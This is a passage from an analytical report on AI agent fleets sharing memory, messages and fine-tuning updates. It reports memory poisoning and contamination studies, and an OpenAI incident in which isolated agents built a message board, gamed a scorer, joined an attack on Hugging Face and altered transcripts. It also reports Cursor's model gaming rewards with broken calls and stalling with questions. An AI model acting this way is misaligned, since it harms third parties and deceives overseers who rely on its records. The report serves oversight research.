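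The model's assumptions about memory are the furthest from practice. Nayyar and colleagues assume that every member knows all of *C* and that *C* never loses anything; otherwise the belief update no longer works. In a real store, instances open only some of the notes and can change or delete them. Hu and colleagues list clutter and competing writes among the problems of shared memory. If one instance has read a note and another has not, the note's contents are private information under the theorem, even though the file is in a shared folder. The true *C* may then be little more than the standing instructions.

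The benefit of shared memory is proportional to how often the second instance reads it. If the second instance opens the shipment note with probability *r* and otherwise follows its own clue, the team succeeds with probability 0.64 + 0.16*r*. At *r* = 0.5 this is 0.72, halfway between the 0.64 for two separate agents and the 0.80 for a single agent.

### What an overseer can learn from the store

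An overseer who can read the store but not the private contexts is in nearly the same position as the coordinator, except that the coordinator chose the prescriptions and so knows how each instance will use what it reads. The overseer has to infer this from the instructions or past behaviour, or by removing a note and checking what changes. Without knowing the prescriptions, the overseer may learn little from the notes. In the cat-and-dog game, for example, someone who sees the light but doesn't know the code learns nothing about the animal.

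If the overseer does know the rules, the store is most informative when the instances rely on it heavily. With no sharing, the overseer of the two shipment instances has an empty store and can predict each action no better than a coin flip. Once both instances follow the note, the overseer can predict both actions with certainty. But if an instance acts on an email without writing anything down, the store has no record of what it did.

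An overseer can predict the team's actions without knowing whether they are right. Based on the store alone, every shipment note has a 0.20 chance of being wrong. If the clue that the second instance ignored agrees with the note, the chance of a mistake falls to about 0.06, and if it contradicts the note, the chance rises to 0.50. If the overseer could see the contradictions and had a person find out the truth in those cases, the team's success rate would rise from 0.80 to 0.96.

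The company could see these contradictions without opening any private context if it had the second instance write its clue to the store too. The instances succeed 80% of the time with or without this extra note, so a company that tuned its fleet only for performance would have no reason to keep it.

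## What does shared memory spread between instances?

In the shipment example, a shared note helped the pair succeed more often but also made them share more mistakes. In that calculation, a note is a clue that is either right or wrong. But language models also reword what they learn before saving it, and later instances judge whether a note applies to their task. Experiments with real models have measured the help and harm this adds.

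### The path of a note

Suppose a supplier sends the purchasing fleet this email: "We will deliver on Thursdays this month, because our driver has hospital appointments on Wednesdays. Please always use our express service." An instance that reads email saves a note for the others: "Supplier delivers on Thursdays (driver in hospital Wednesdays). Always use express service."

The note is already worse than the email, even though the instance made nothing up. It leaves out the words "this month", so it will be false in a few weeks. It includes a fact about the driver's health that is irrelevant to buying parts. A request that the supplier made in its own interest now looks like company policy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) follows memories through writing, storage, retrieval and action, and points out that a summariser with full permission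 to write can still turn someone's tentative claim into an apparent fact.

The software may merge the stored note with others. A scheduled process like Anthropic's "dreaming" might find similar notes about two suppliers and write a general lesson, "Use express service for deliveries." The lesson applies even to suppliers who never asked for express service, and it has no link to either email. According to Lin and colleagues, a lesson like this can rank higher in later searches and seem more authoritative than the entries it came from. Deleting the original note would not remove the lesson. In one experiment they describe, agents built new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, because the skills derived from them remained.

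An ordering instance then looks for information about the supplier. Search software typically ranks notes by how well they match the task, so a highly ranked note may no longer be true or may have been meant for a different reader. The search also brings the driver's hospital visits into the context of an instance that writes to people outside the company. Lin and colleagues cite tests with synthetic users in which searches of a pooled store returned entries that belonged to someone else.

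Finally, the ordering instance pays for express delivery, and if a factory manager asks about the schedule, it may mention the driver's treatment. It might also save the note "Ordered by express service, as usual." The next instance to search the store will find two notes in favour of express service, although both come from one email.

### Why the reader trusts the store

A new employee who found the note might ask who wrote it and when, but an instance often can't, because the note may not name its source and the instance that wrote it may have finished its session. In the purchasing fleet, another group reads email, so an ordering instance may be unable to check the original email. The company may also have told every instance to check the store before starting work. This is usually good advice, since most notes are right and an instance that verified each one would lose much of their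 benefit.

Models catch some false notes on their own. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) tested 20 models from nine families and found that all were susceptible to contamination from state that lasts across sessions, at rates from 20 to 100 percent. The models tended to correct planted facts that contradicted their training, but planted preferences persisted. A purchasing fleet mostly stores things like delivery days and negotiated prices, which no model could have learned in training, so this self-correction probably gives it little protection.

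*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, argues that corrupt state can spread through a shared store faster than checks on individual agents can contain it, because every agent trusts the store. It proposes that writing something to shared memory should never silently widen its *scope*, the set of instances or users allowed to read or write it. The period covered by the supplier's note also widened, from one month to all months, and a list of permitted readers would not show that change.

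Instances can trust harmful notes for the same reasons. Lin and colleagues review experiments in which attackers planted entries in agents' memory and changed what the agents did in later sessions. They also describe a study in which agents given bad goals could leave those goals in persistent state for later agents to pursue, including agents running on a different model.

### Good notes for the wrong user

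Shared memory can cause errors even when everyone acts in good faith and every note is correct. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a hospital database. A user asks an agent to count last year's patients, and the agent correctly answers 0 for the calendar year. Another user asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent correctly answers 2. The agent stores this definition and applies it when a third user asks the original question, so it wrongly answers 2.

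To measure this, Yang and colleagues ran the later user's task twice, with and without the earlier conversation in memory. If *S* is the store before that conversation and *S⁺* the store after it, the two answers for a later user *v* with request *x* are

*y⁻ = f(v, x, R(S, v, x))*

*y⁺ = f(v, x, R(S⁺, v, x))*

*R* is again the retrieval step, and *f* is the agent. *Contamination* occurs when material added by the earlier conversation makes the answer worse. Both runs have the same user and request, so the comparison separates the effect of the stored material from the difficulty of the task.

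They wrote 34 conventions by hand, each sensible for the person who introduced it, and paired each with up to three related tasks from other users. They ran every pair three times using OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the two systems they tested answers questions about hospital records by writing code, and keeps its past solutions as worked examples. Contamination affected 60 percent of its runs on one database and 71 percent on another. The other system is an assistant in a simulated Slack workspace, where it can see everyone's earlier conversations. Contamination affected 57 percent of its runs.

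These error rates are much higher than a company should expect, because the researchers chose later tasks that each convention was likely to disturb and kept only those the agent completed correctly without it. The results measure how often GPT-4o misapplied a convention once a relevant one was in memory. The study also used few conventions, and the model is now old.

The way the errors occurred may matter more than their frequency. In the hospital system, a convention such as rounding costs to whole numbers became part of the saved code. An agent that copied the code also copied the rounding, even after a filter had removed the sentence that explained it. On one database, 98 percent of the failures were confident wrong answers and the other 2 percent produced no answer, so a monitor that looks for error messages would miss nearly all of them. On the other database, which needed more complicated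 queries, the altered code broke more often, and 41 percent of failures produced no answer.

### Claims that gain authority

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with their users, leads an agent to save a claim it should have questioned. In one case, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and recommends a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as the user's preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, but the agent still advises the client to catalogue and keep everything.

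The benchmark has 1,600 tasks built from 100 claims. In each task, the agent has a five-turn conversation that contains the claim. The researchers then erase the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new session, which is a separate instance connected to the old one only by what the agent chose to save. They tested 16 models with two agent programs, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1 percent of runs where the agent had saved it, and in 35.6 percent of runs where it had not.

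This comparison could exaggerate the effect of the notes because the agents decided what to save, and an agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the gap of 32.5 points shrank only to 28.4 when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, and to 25.3 when they compared runs with the same model and program. Editing the saved notes also made later answers rely on the claim less. The notes therefore seem to cause a good part of the gap.

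Agents also changed claims when saving them. In 38.8 percent of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, for example by recording an opinion as an established fact. In 25 percent, the note left out that the claim came from the user. Saved claims also affected answers to questions about other subjects, where the failure rate was 43.4 percent with a saved note and 17.8 percent without one.

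The latest models in four families failed less often than their predecessors, but saving the claim raised their failure rate by a larger factor. When the claim stayed in the conversation, the new models failed 16.8 percent of the time and the old ones 47.3 percent. When it was saved as a note, the rates rose to 40.8 percent and 75.9 percent, which is 2.4 times the unsaved rate for the new models and 1.6 times for the old ones.

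The conversations were scripted, and a language model graded the answers. Each test involved only one user, so the study does not measure how claims spread to other people. The problem could be harder to notice in a shared store, because someone who never made the claim has no reason to recognise it in an answer.

### More facts found, more facts exposed

A shared memory store can improve the work and weaken privacy. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 265 invented workplace scenarios in which several users share a system of agents. For every fact in a scenario, the benchmark specifies whether the task requires it and which users may know it. For instance, someone arranging a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the colleague has an oncology appointment.

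The main test of memory used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 36 scenarios, each run three times. Every user had an agent, and the agents could message one another directly. In the version with memory, each agent had a private store, and all agents could read and write a common one. The instructions varied in how strongly they stressed privacy.

| Privacy instruction | Needed facts gathered (without → with memory) | Restricted facts exposed to a wrong user | Inappropriate facts used or passed on |
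|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% → 92.6% | 28.0% → 50.0% | 31.8% → 19.5% |
| Low | 65.0% → 88.7% | 22.0% → 45.9% | 22.6% → 16.1% |
| High | 50.1% → 64.3% | 14.9% → 35.6% | 10.3% → 6.5% |

With memory, the agents gathered 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more of the facts they needed, but exposure to the wrong users also rose by 20.7 to 23.9 points. The last column improved, mainly because the agents exchanged about 3 messages per run instead of about 14. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the violations had moved from the messages to the memory.

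Most of this comes from sharing memory rather than from having memory at all. In a further comparison under the strictest privacy instruction, agents with only private stores exposed 13.4 percent of restricted facts, the same as agents with no memory, and gathered slightly fewer of the facts they needed. Agents with only a shared store exposed 34.4 percent of restricted facts, and the share of needed facts gathered rose from 53.9 to 68.2 percent.

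The trade-off was worse in systems where all messages went through a coordinator. These systems already gathered more facts without memory, so memory added only 4.6 to 7.8 points, while exposure rose by 29.7 to 38.9 points.

Exposure is a broad measure because it counts any fact that, in at least one of the three runs, is in a store the wrong user's agent can read, even if the agent never reads it. The gains also need careful interpretation, since an agent can gather the right facts and still make the wrong decision. The main memory test used only 36 synthetic scenarios and one model, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their exact size.

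In the benchmark, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent with access to everything passed on only 0.2 percent of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7 percent of private details attached to something useful. The driver's hospital appointments are a detail of the second kind, because they explain the delivery day.

### What sharing gains

Two studies compared shared memory with private memory to see how much instances learn from other people's work. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents pool lessons about how to do a task but keep each user's preferences private. The researchers tested this with four models on web navigation, simulated errands such as deliveries and travel bookings, and coding. Compared with memory of only the same user's experience, sharing raised the rate of correct steps in web navigation by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, average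 success on errands by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and coding scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points.

Sharing helped by filling gaps in users' own memories. With one of the models, Hu, Zhao and colleagues redistributed the same web-navigation experience among 20 simulated users. Sharing added 4.1 points when no user's own memory covered a task's website, and 1.3 points when about half the tasks had such coverage. The benefit disappeared when nearly all did. An instance buying from a supplier for the first time therefore has much more to gain from the fleet's notes than one that has dealt with the supplier for months.

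Shared lessons were also more sensitive to the quality of their sources. Replacing expert demonstrations with the model's own attempts, including failed ones, lowered the score by 5.9 points with shared memory and by 1.5 with private memory. Private memory was helping less to begin with, since in this test it contained nothing about the website at hand.

In another version, agents could also see other users' preferences. The software labelled each preference with its owner, and the agents had instructions not to put other users' preferences ahead of the current user's. Some agents used them anyway. An audit that counted a case only if a model confirmed it three times traced 235 of 6,809 failures on errands and 166 of 4,904 coding failures to another user's preference. Both shares are about 3.4 percent, but one model, Google's Gemma 4, reached 10.7 percent on coding. These are percentages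 of failed tasks, not of all tasks.

In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) found larger gains. They combined five synthetic users with seven agents, each a pairing of a model and a harness, and had the agents attempt coding, spreadsheet and other computer tasks over three rounds. In the last round, the pass rate was 72.0 percent without memory and 77.6 percent when each combination of user and agent had private memory. A single memory shared by all combinations raised it to 85.5 percent. The best system reached 89.8 percent by deciding whether each lesson should go to everyone, one user, one type of agent or only the original combination.

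Many of these tasks had come up in earlier rounds, so part of the gain came from reusing solutions. On tasks that nobody had attempted before, the selective system still beat having no memory by 10.1 points and the single store by 5.5. With the single store, however, agents followed only 11 percent of the preferences users had stated in the first round, no better than with no memory, compared with 80 percent with private memory. Including the work of writing the notes, the best system cost about eleven times as much per task as having no memory.

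Wang and colleagues report far fewer privacy failures than Gupta and colleagues. At most 0.02 percent of their checks of the selective system found a planted private fact in memory where it did not belong. The system keeps private material away from the part that writes shared notes, which probably helps. The test was also easier in one respect, because the private facts were in files unrelated to the task, such as a half-completed loan application, and agents opened those files in only a minority of attempts. In *PiSAs*, many of the private details were attached to information that the agents needed.

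### What any shared database would spread

Some of these harms do not require a language model. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026) recounts a 2023 fault in ChatGPT that showed some users other people's names, billing addresses and partial card numbers. A bug in ordinary software for managing database connections caused the fault. Outdated prices can also spread through a conventional database. Much of the exposure in *PiSAs* resembles what happens when people put confidential facts in a folder that everyone can open.

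Language models can also misinterpret what they store or retrieve. A model may drop a qualification when it writes a note, or apply one user's definition to another user's question, whereas a conventional database normally returns a record as someone entered it. People make similar mistakes with shared documents, but an agent can repeat them across many tasks before anyone checks the original.

Access rules help less with errors of this kind. The company could block the ordering instances from reading about the driver's hospital visits. But those instances are supposed to read the delivery day, and they could have permission to read it without knowing that it was true for only one month.

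## What have deployed fleets shown?

In the experiments on shared memory, researchers decided beforehand what the agents would share, but companies that run fleets don't always know what their instances share. In some fleets, instances have coordinated as the operator intended. In others, they have influenced one another by accident, and in at least one large case they coordinated in ways the operator had tried to prevent.

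### Ten engineers in Barcelona

In September 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks described a week in which it put ten engineers in one room to see how much software they could build with AI agents. Their project was a system for deciding which flights a simulated airline should cancel and which planes it should swap when a plane breaks down or a crew member falls ill. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) reports that they built the system in four days and that the agents began to coordinate through a medium nobody had designed for that purpose.

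All the agents worked in one code repository and from one specification with numbered sections. The engineers told them to write plans for their sections and keep the plans in the repository. The automated builds had problems because so many agents were changing the code, so the engineers required the agents to continually save their changes to the common version and fetch everyone else's. Because the plans were in the same repository, each agent could then also see what the others intended to do and how far they had got.

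One agent was writing a component to check whether a recovery plan is valid, and another was writing the search for such plans, which needed the checker. Both agents' work plans noted where the two parts would have to join. When one agent marked a line of its work plan as in progress, the other left that work alone, and once the line was finished, it found notes on how the first had done it. After the engineers noticed this, they started to use it. They told one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that another was building and to integrate it when it arrived, and the agent did so.

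Edwards-Alexander recognised the arrangement as a *blackboard system*, a design that goes back to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program described in 1980. Hearsay-II had separate specialist programs for sounds, words and phrases, which communicated through a shared data structure, the blackboard, rather than calling one another directly. Each program monitored the blackboard and posted a guess whenever it found data it could use. A guess about a word could help the phrase program, and a likely phrase could help settle a doubtful word. In 1986 the computer scientist David Gelernter and others developed the idea into the *tuple space*, a shared memory where any program can leave a labelled piece of data for any program that searches for it.

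Hearsay-II also had a scheduler that chose which specialist to run next. The repository had no scheduler, and the coordination was fragile. The agents' constant saving overloaded the automated tests, so the engineers told them to share only larger, more complete changes, and the steady flow of updates stopped. The team traced the behaviour to a single prompt, but Edwards-Alexander doubts that they could reliably reproduce it and recommends a separate channel built for coordination.

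The account covers one practice project and has no comparison with agents that couldn't see each other's plans, so it does not show how much the coordination helped. It is more informative about oversight, because a rule about when to save code opened a channel between the agents, and a later change to that rule mostly closed it. Someone listing the fleet's communication channels would probably have missed this one.

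### Very large runs

Other fleets share information by design. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents solved the problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started.

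OpenAI gave some groups versions of the problem that called for a proof and others versions that called for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents also worked for about 50 hours on a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. After those agents solved it, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to start from.

OpenAI also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts, some of which went to the successful group. From then on, the groups were no longer independent, even if their agents could not message each other, so agreement between two of them would have been weaker evidence that both were right. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof, because software can check the result, and OpenAI spent another 17 hours on a version that could be checked this way.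 A purchasing fleet has no such check on whether a supplier delivers on Thursdays.

During the run, OpenAI also moved the agents to a further trained version of the model. The project continued with different weights, so an overseer who defined the agent by its weights would have had to start a new record halfway through.

OpenAI reports much less about supervision. It says that it maintained "monitoring and isolation" throughout but does not describe either. It also does not explain how the agents in a group divided the work, or whether they shared files as well as messages. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Reading one every ten seconds would take a person 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, so people could have read only a small sample during the run.

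*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search for new enzymes that Anthropic organised. Scientists gave Claude a single brief to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around one family of enzymes. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The often-quoted figure of about 950 agents is a count of sessions (949), and fewer agents may have been running at any one time.

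The scientists rejoined at the end to review 19 reports filed by the agents. That is one report for every 50 sessions, so the scientists depended on the agents to decide what was worth their attention. The reviewing agents ran on the same model, so their checks were not fully independent. Constantin describes how the agents divided the work but not how much of each other's work the sessions could read.

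The most important find came from a side investigation. A Claude agent reading raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats and searched the literature before filing its report. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) uses the session transcripts to show that Claude spotted the pattern by examining the sequences directly. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the scientists with "only high-level direction".

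The origin of the idea is in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a University of Copenhagen scientist says the finding matches research his team had shared with Claude. Anthropic says it did not train Claude on users' transcripts. Session records can show which instance produced an idea and what it had read beforehand, but not what the model had already learned in training.

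Both accounts come from the company that ran the fleet and describe a run that succeeded. The same is true of Carlini's account of the 16 instances that wrote a compiler "without active human intervention". All three are good evidence that large fleets can divide work and combine the results, because other people can test a proof, an enzyme or a compiler. They don't show how often similar runs fail.

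### Sharing in ordinary products

Companies can now buy or download shared agent memory for everyday work. In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent released a test version of Team Memory, an open-source memory hub for all the agents on a team. It stores users' preferences and past decisions, procedures learned from completed work, pages made from documents, and a map of the team's code (Kerner, 2026, *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*). A team can give each agent only what it needs, such as market studies for a research agent and the code map for a coding agent.

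Each item starts out private to its owner, who can share it with the whole team, certain users or roles, or one particular agent. These settings prevent some accidental exposure, because sharing takes a deliberate step. Procedures also go through a review before anyone shares them.

Tencent's documentation covers ownership, versions and status, but Kerner found no process in it for correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, and no way to settle a conflict between two agents' memories.

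OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, connects to WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and other messaging services through a single gateway, which directs each incoming message to a long-lived session. It stores session transcripts and other material as shared state, so earlier exchanges can affect later ones. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that an error or a private detail can therefore persist across time, messaging services and users. When several people use one installation, any of them can influence what it does for the others.

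How much one person's conversation can affect another's depends on which conversations the gateway puts together. If two colleagues' messages reach the same session, one instance has both conversations in its context, so one colleague's request can affect the other's answer without any note passing between instances. A monitor on that session would cover everything that happened, but it would also have to track which information belonged to whom. A permission limit on the session would likewise apply to both people, who may have different rights.

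Jin and colleagues base their warning on OpenClaw's design, and it applies only where state is shared, isolation is weak or an affected context is accessed later. The evidence on Team Memory also concerns design. Neither product's documentation shows how often accidental influence causes harm in real offices, and the controlled contamination studies remain the best measurements available.

### The message board at OpenAI

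The best-documented case of coordination against an operator's wishes happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and intended to keep them completely separate. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. While looking for a way to cheat, agents noticed traces of one another in an internal service that supplied their software packages, and one of them set up a message board.

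More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By July 13, five days later, about 1,200 had taken part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents put most of their effort into finding a general way to fool the test's automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents on the board soon divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this agent. The agents also adopted conventions for holding, vetoing and owning work on shared infrastructure, although these sometimes broke down into conflict. The agents ran on at least two different models, so grouping instances by their weights would have separated agents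 that were working together.

Some agents risked ruining their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. This seems to be evidence against indexical goals, since an agent that cared only about its own success would have had little reason to volunteer. The sacrifice may often have been small, though, because recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and told at least one that it no longer had a score to lose.

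Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. They joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. That percentage does not apply to instances in general, because the agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had started, and many had got there by looking for a way to cheat.

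The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so outsiders know far more about this case than about any other here. But about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed were unreliable in places, because an agent had made the record show a different action from the one it took. All these changes were small, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people.

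A second case is described in less detail. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites a reconstruction of a public wiki's history that found about 18,000 posts by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems. In some of the posts, agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. The two cases show that this kind of coordination happens, but both involve one company's agents, and neither shows how often it happens in ordinary business fleets.

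### An epidemic model

Wu and colleagues at a Tencent security lab compare an unsafe plan to an infection to explain how such episodes can grow when most agents behave well most of the time. A session is *susceptible* while its context is clean, *exposed* once it has received the plan, *infected* if it acts on the plan or passes it on, and *recovered* when it corrects itself or someone stops it. The weights never change, so a recovered session can be infected again.

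An outbreak needs a first case. If each decision has a small probability *p* of producing an unsafe plan, and the fleet makes *M* independent decisions, the probability of at least one is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ*

Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 and each of the 40 purchasing instances makes 250 decisions. The fleet then makes 10,000 decisions, and the probability of at least one unsafe plan is about 63 percent.

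Whether the plan spreads depends on other quantities. In the simplest version of the model, an infected session exposes *d* others before it recovers, and each of those adopts the plan with probability *q*. The average number of new infections per infected session is

*R₀ = dq*

If each infected instance exposes four others and *q* is 0.2, then *R₀* is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 instances on average, including the first. If *q* is 0.4, *R₀* is 1.6, and the plan can spread through much of the fleet. Making the first unsafe plan rarer reduces the number of outbreaks but not their size. To make them smaller, the company has to limit how many others each infected instance exposes, make instances less likely to adopt the plan, or stop infected ones sooner.

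A memory store makes the last option less effective, because notes left by an infected instance can keep exposing other instances after it recovers.

Wu and colleagues built 20 simulated workplace scenarios to measure how easily models adopt an unsafe plan. The scenarios included refunds, medical email and software releases. In one condition, the model had a legitimate task. In another, a user directly asked for something prohibited. In the third, the model took over an unfinished session that contained the same request, a previous agent's research, and a prohibited action ready to carry out. A modified model with weakened safeguards had written these unfinished sessions. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model carried out the prohibited action.

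| Model | Legitimate task | Direct request | Inherited session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the four models were much more likely to finish a prohibited action that another agent had prepared than to do the same thing on request. Qwen complied with nearly every direct request, so its rate had little room to rise. With only one run per scenario, the increase is statistically clear for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 but not for the other two. A model with no incidents in 20 legitimate tasks could still misbehave 13 percent of the time on such tasks.

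The prepared action seems to have mattered more than the amount of history. When the researchers cut the history to a quarter, a half or three quarters of its length, DeepSeek did nothing prohibited, but every run timed out or ended with the task unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash caused harm in 6 of 60 shortened sessions, and in all 6 the remaining history still contained a complete prepared action. In a purchasing fleet, a draft order in a shared folder might therefore be more dangerous than a note recommending the same order. This part of the study was exploratory, and the inherited material appeared as the model's own earlier work, which probably influences a model more than a colleague's note would.

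The model also requires a path between sessions. Wu and colleagues examined 14 setups that researchers use to test many agents in parallel, where each agent is supposed to work alone. The results depended on the configuration:

- With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a program for coding tasks, two supposedly separate environments joined the same network, and one could read information from the other. Turning off the network for the receiving environment closed the path.
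- The scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, reused one workspace for repeated attempts at a task, so that one attempt could overwrite files from another.
- Some web-browsing tests gave different runs the same applications and user accounts. The researchers identified this as a possible channel but did not test it.
- Harbor, another testing program, gave each run its own network, and the same kind of transfer failed.

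Shared workspaces can distort a test even if no agent misbehaves, because one attempt's score may partly reflect another attempt. Like a memory store, they can also connect runs that happen at different times.

The audit shows that these paths existed but doesn't show that agents would find them. The researchers supplied the network location and used no language model in the transfers. They also tested the paths separately from the inherited sessions, so they never observed an unsafe plan spreading from one agent to the next. They don't claim to have explained the OpenAI board. Its members may have found it through an unidentified channel, started from the same clues, or discovered it independently.

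## What changes when instances share fine-tuning updates?

If a developer trains on one instance's experience, that experience can still reach another instance after every folder and network path between them is closed. The developer collects records of what some instances did, uses them to change the weights, and loads the new weights into every instance.

### From one user's reaction to everyone's model

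The coding company Cursor runs this loop many times a week. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on which suggestions people accept. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability *p* of acceptance, the average reward for showing it is

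*0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25*

Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model learns, without being told, to make no suggestion when *p* is below 25 percent. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, whereas most other providers release new models every few months.

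Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour training cycle for Composer, the Cursor model that carries out larger coding tasks. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs a set of tests before release. The short cycle helps because training works best on data from the version being trained.

Composer learned two bad habits this way, neither of which began as a message from one instance to another. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A single clarifying question looks sensible, but Cursor noticed this habit by monitoring how often the model edited code.

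Research systems extend the loop to other kinds of work. *CLaaS* (2026) places continual training behind an ordinary chat interface, so a model improves while people use it. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) addresses settings where a developer usually can't access users' environments and gets feedback as text, such as an error message, instead of a score. Its method extracts lessons from that text, trains them into the model and redeploys the model to gather more feedback. bayesiansapien's *LWD — Learning While Deploying* (2026) summarises a similar design for robots, in which experience from a whole fleet, including human interventions, improves one shared policy.

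### Compared with a memory store

| | Memory store | Fine-tuning update |
|---|---|---|
| Can people read what passed on? | Yes, it is text | No, they can only test how the model behaves |
| Can they trace its source? | Yes, if the store records who wrote each note and from what | Usually to a batch of training data, rarely to one interaction |
| Can they limit it to some instances? | Yes, by choosing which sessions get the store | Only by running different weights for different instances |
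| Can they undo it? | They can delete one note, though lessons derived from it may remain | They can restore the old weights, but lose everything else learned since |
| How fast does it spread? | At once, but only to instances that read it | In hours or months, then to every instance that loads it |

Suppose the company with the purchasing fleet trains its model on whether factory managers approve each order. The managers notice late parts but never see delivery charges, so orders sent by express service earn higher rewards. After an update, all the ordering instances choose express service more often. The supplier's email in the earlier example had the same result, but in that case the company could find a note and delete it.

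Undoing an update is in one respect easier than cleaning a memory store, because restoring last week's weights removes the whole change, including parts nobody had identified. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the rest of the update is much harder. The fault can also return, because orders placed by the faulty version are still in the company's records and may be used in the next round of training.

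Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* expects companies to adopt memory and revised instructions first, because people can inspect and reverse them. It expects companies to hold off on routine weight changes until they have good answers on privacy, auditing and rollback. Research has so far given them limited help with managing either kind of update. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on lasting agent state, which includes weights, and found more attention to storing and retrieving it than to governing or repairing it.

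### Traits in unrelated data

Reading the training data first does not always let a developer control an update, as experiments on *subliminal learning* show. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, in which researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student never saw the instructions, yet it sometimes picked up the teacher's love of cats.

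Nief and colleagues looked for the cause in two open models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. They used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights *W₀* alone and learns a small addition to them, called an *adapter*:

*W = W₀ + (α/r)BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices, *α* sets the size of the change, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the change can be. The trait transferred best at intermediate ranks. One group of Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for wolves. They mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of their answers before training, and afterwards in 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the effect disappeared. They think that at some ranks the adapter learns to imitate the teacher's numbers in a way that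 also transfers the preference.

The effect also depended on the standing instructions. Students trained at rank 8 with instructions that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of answers when given the same instructions, but in 0.9 percent when the instructions called them Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to pass on a trait.

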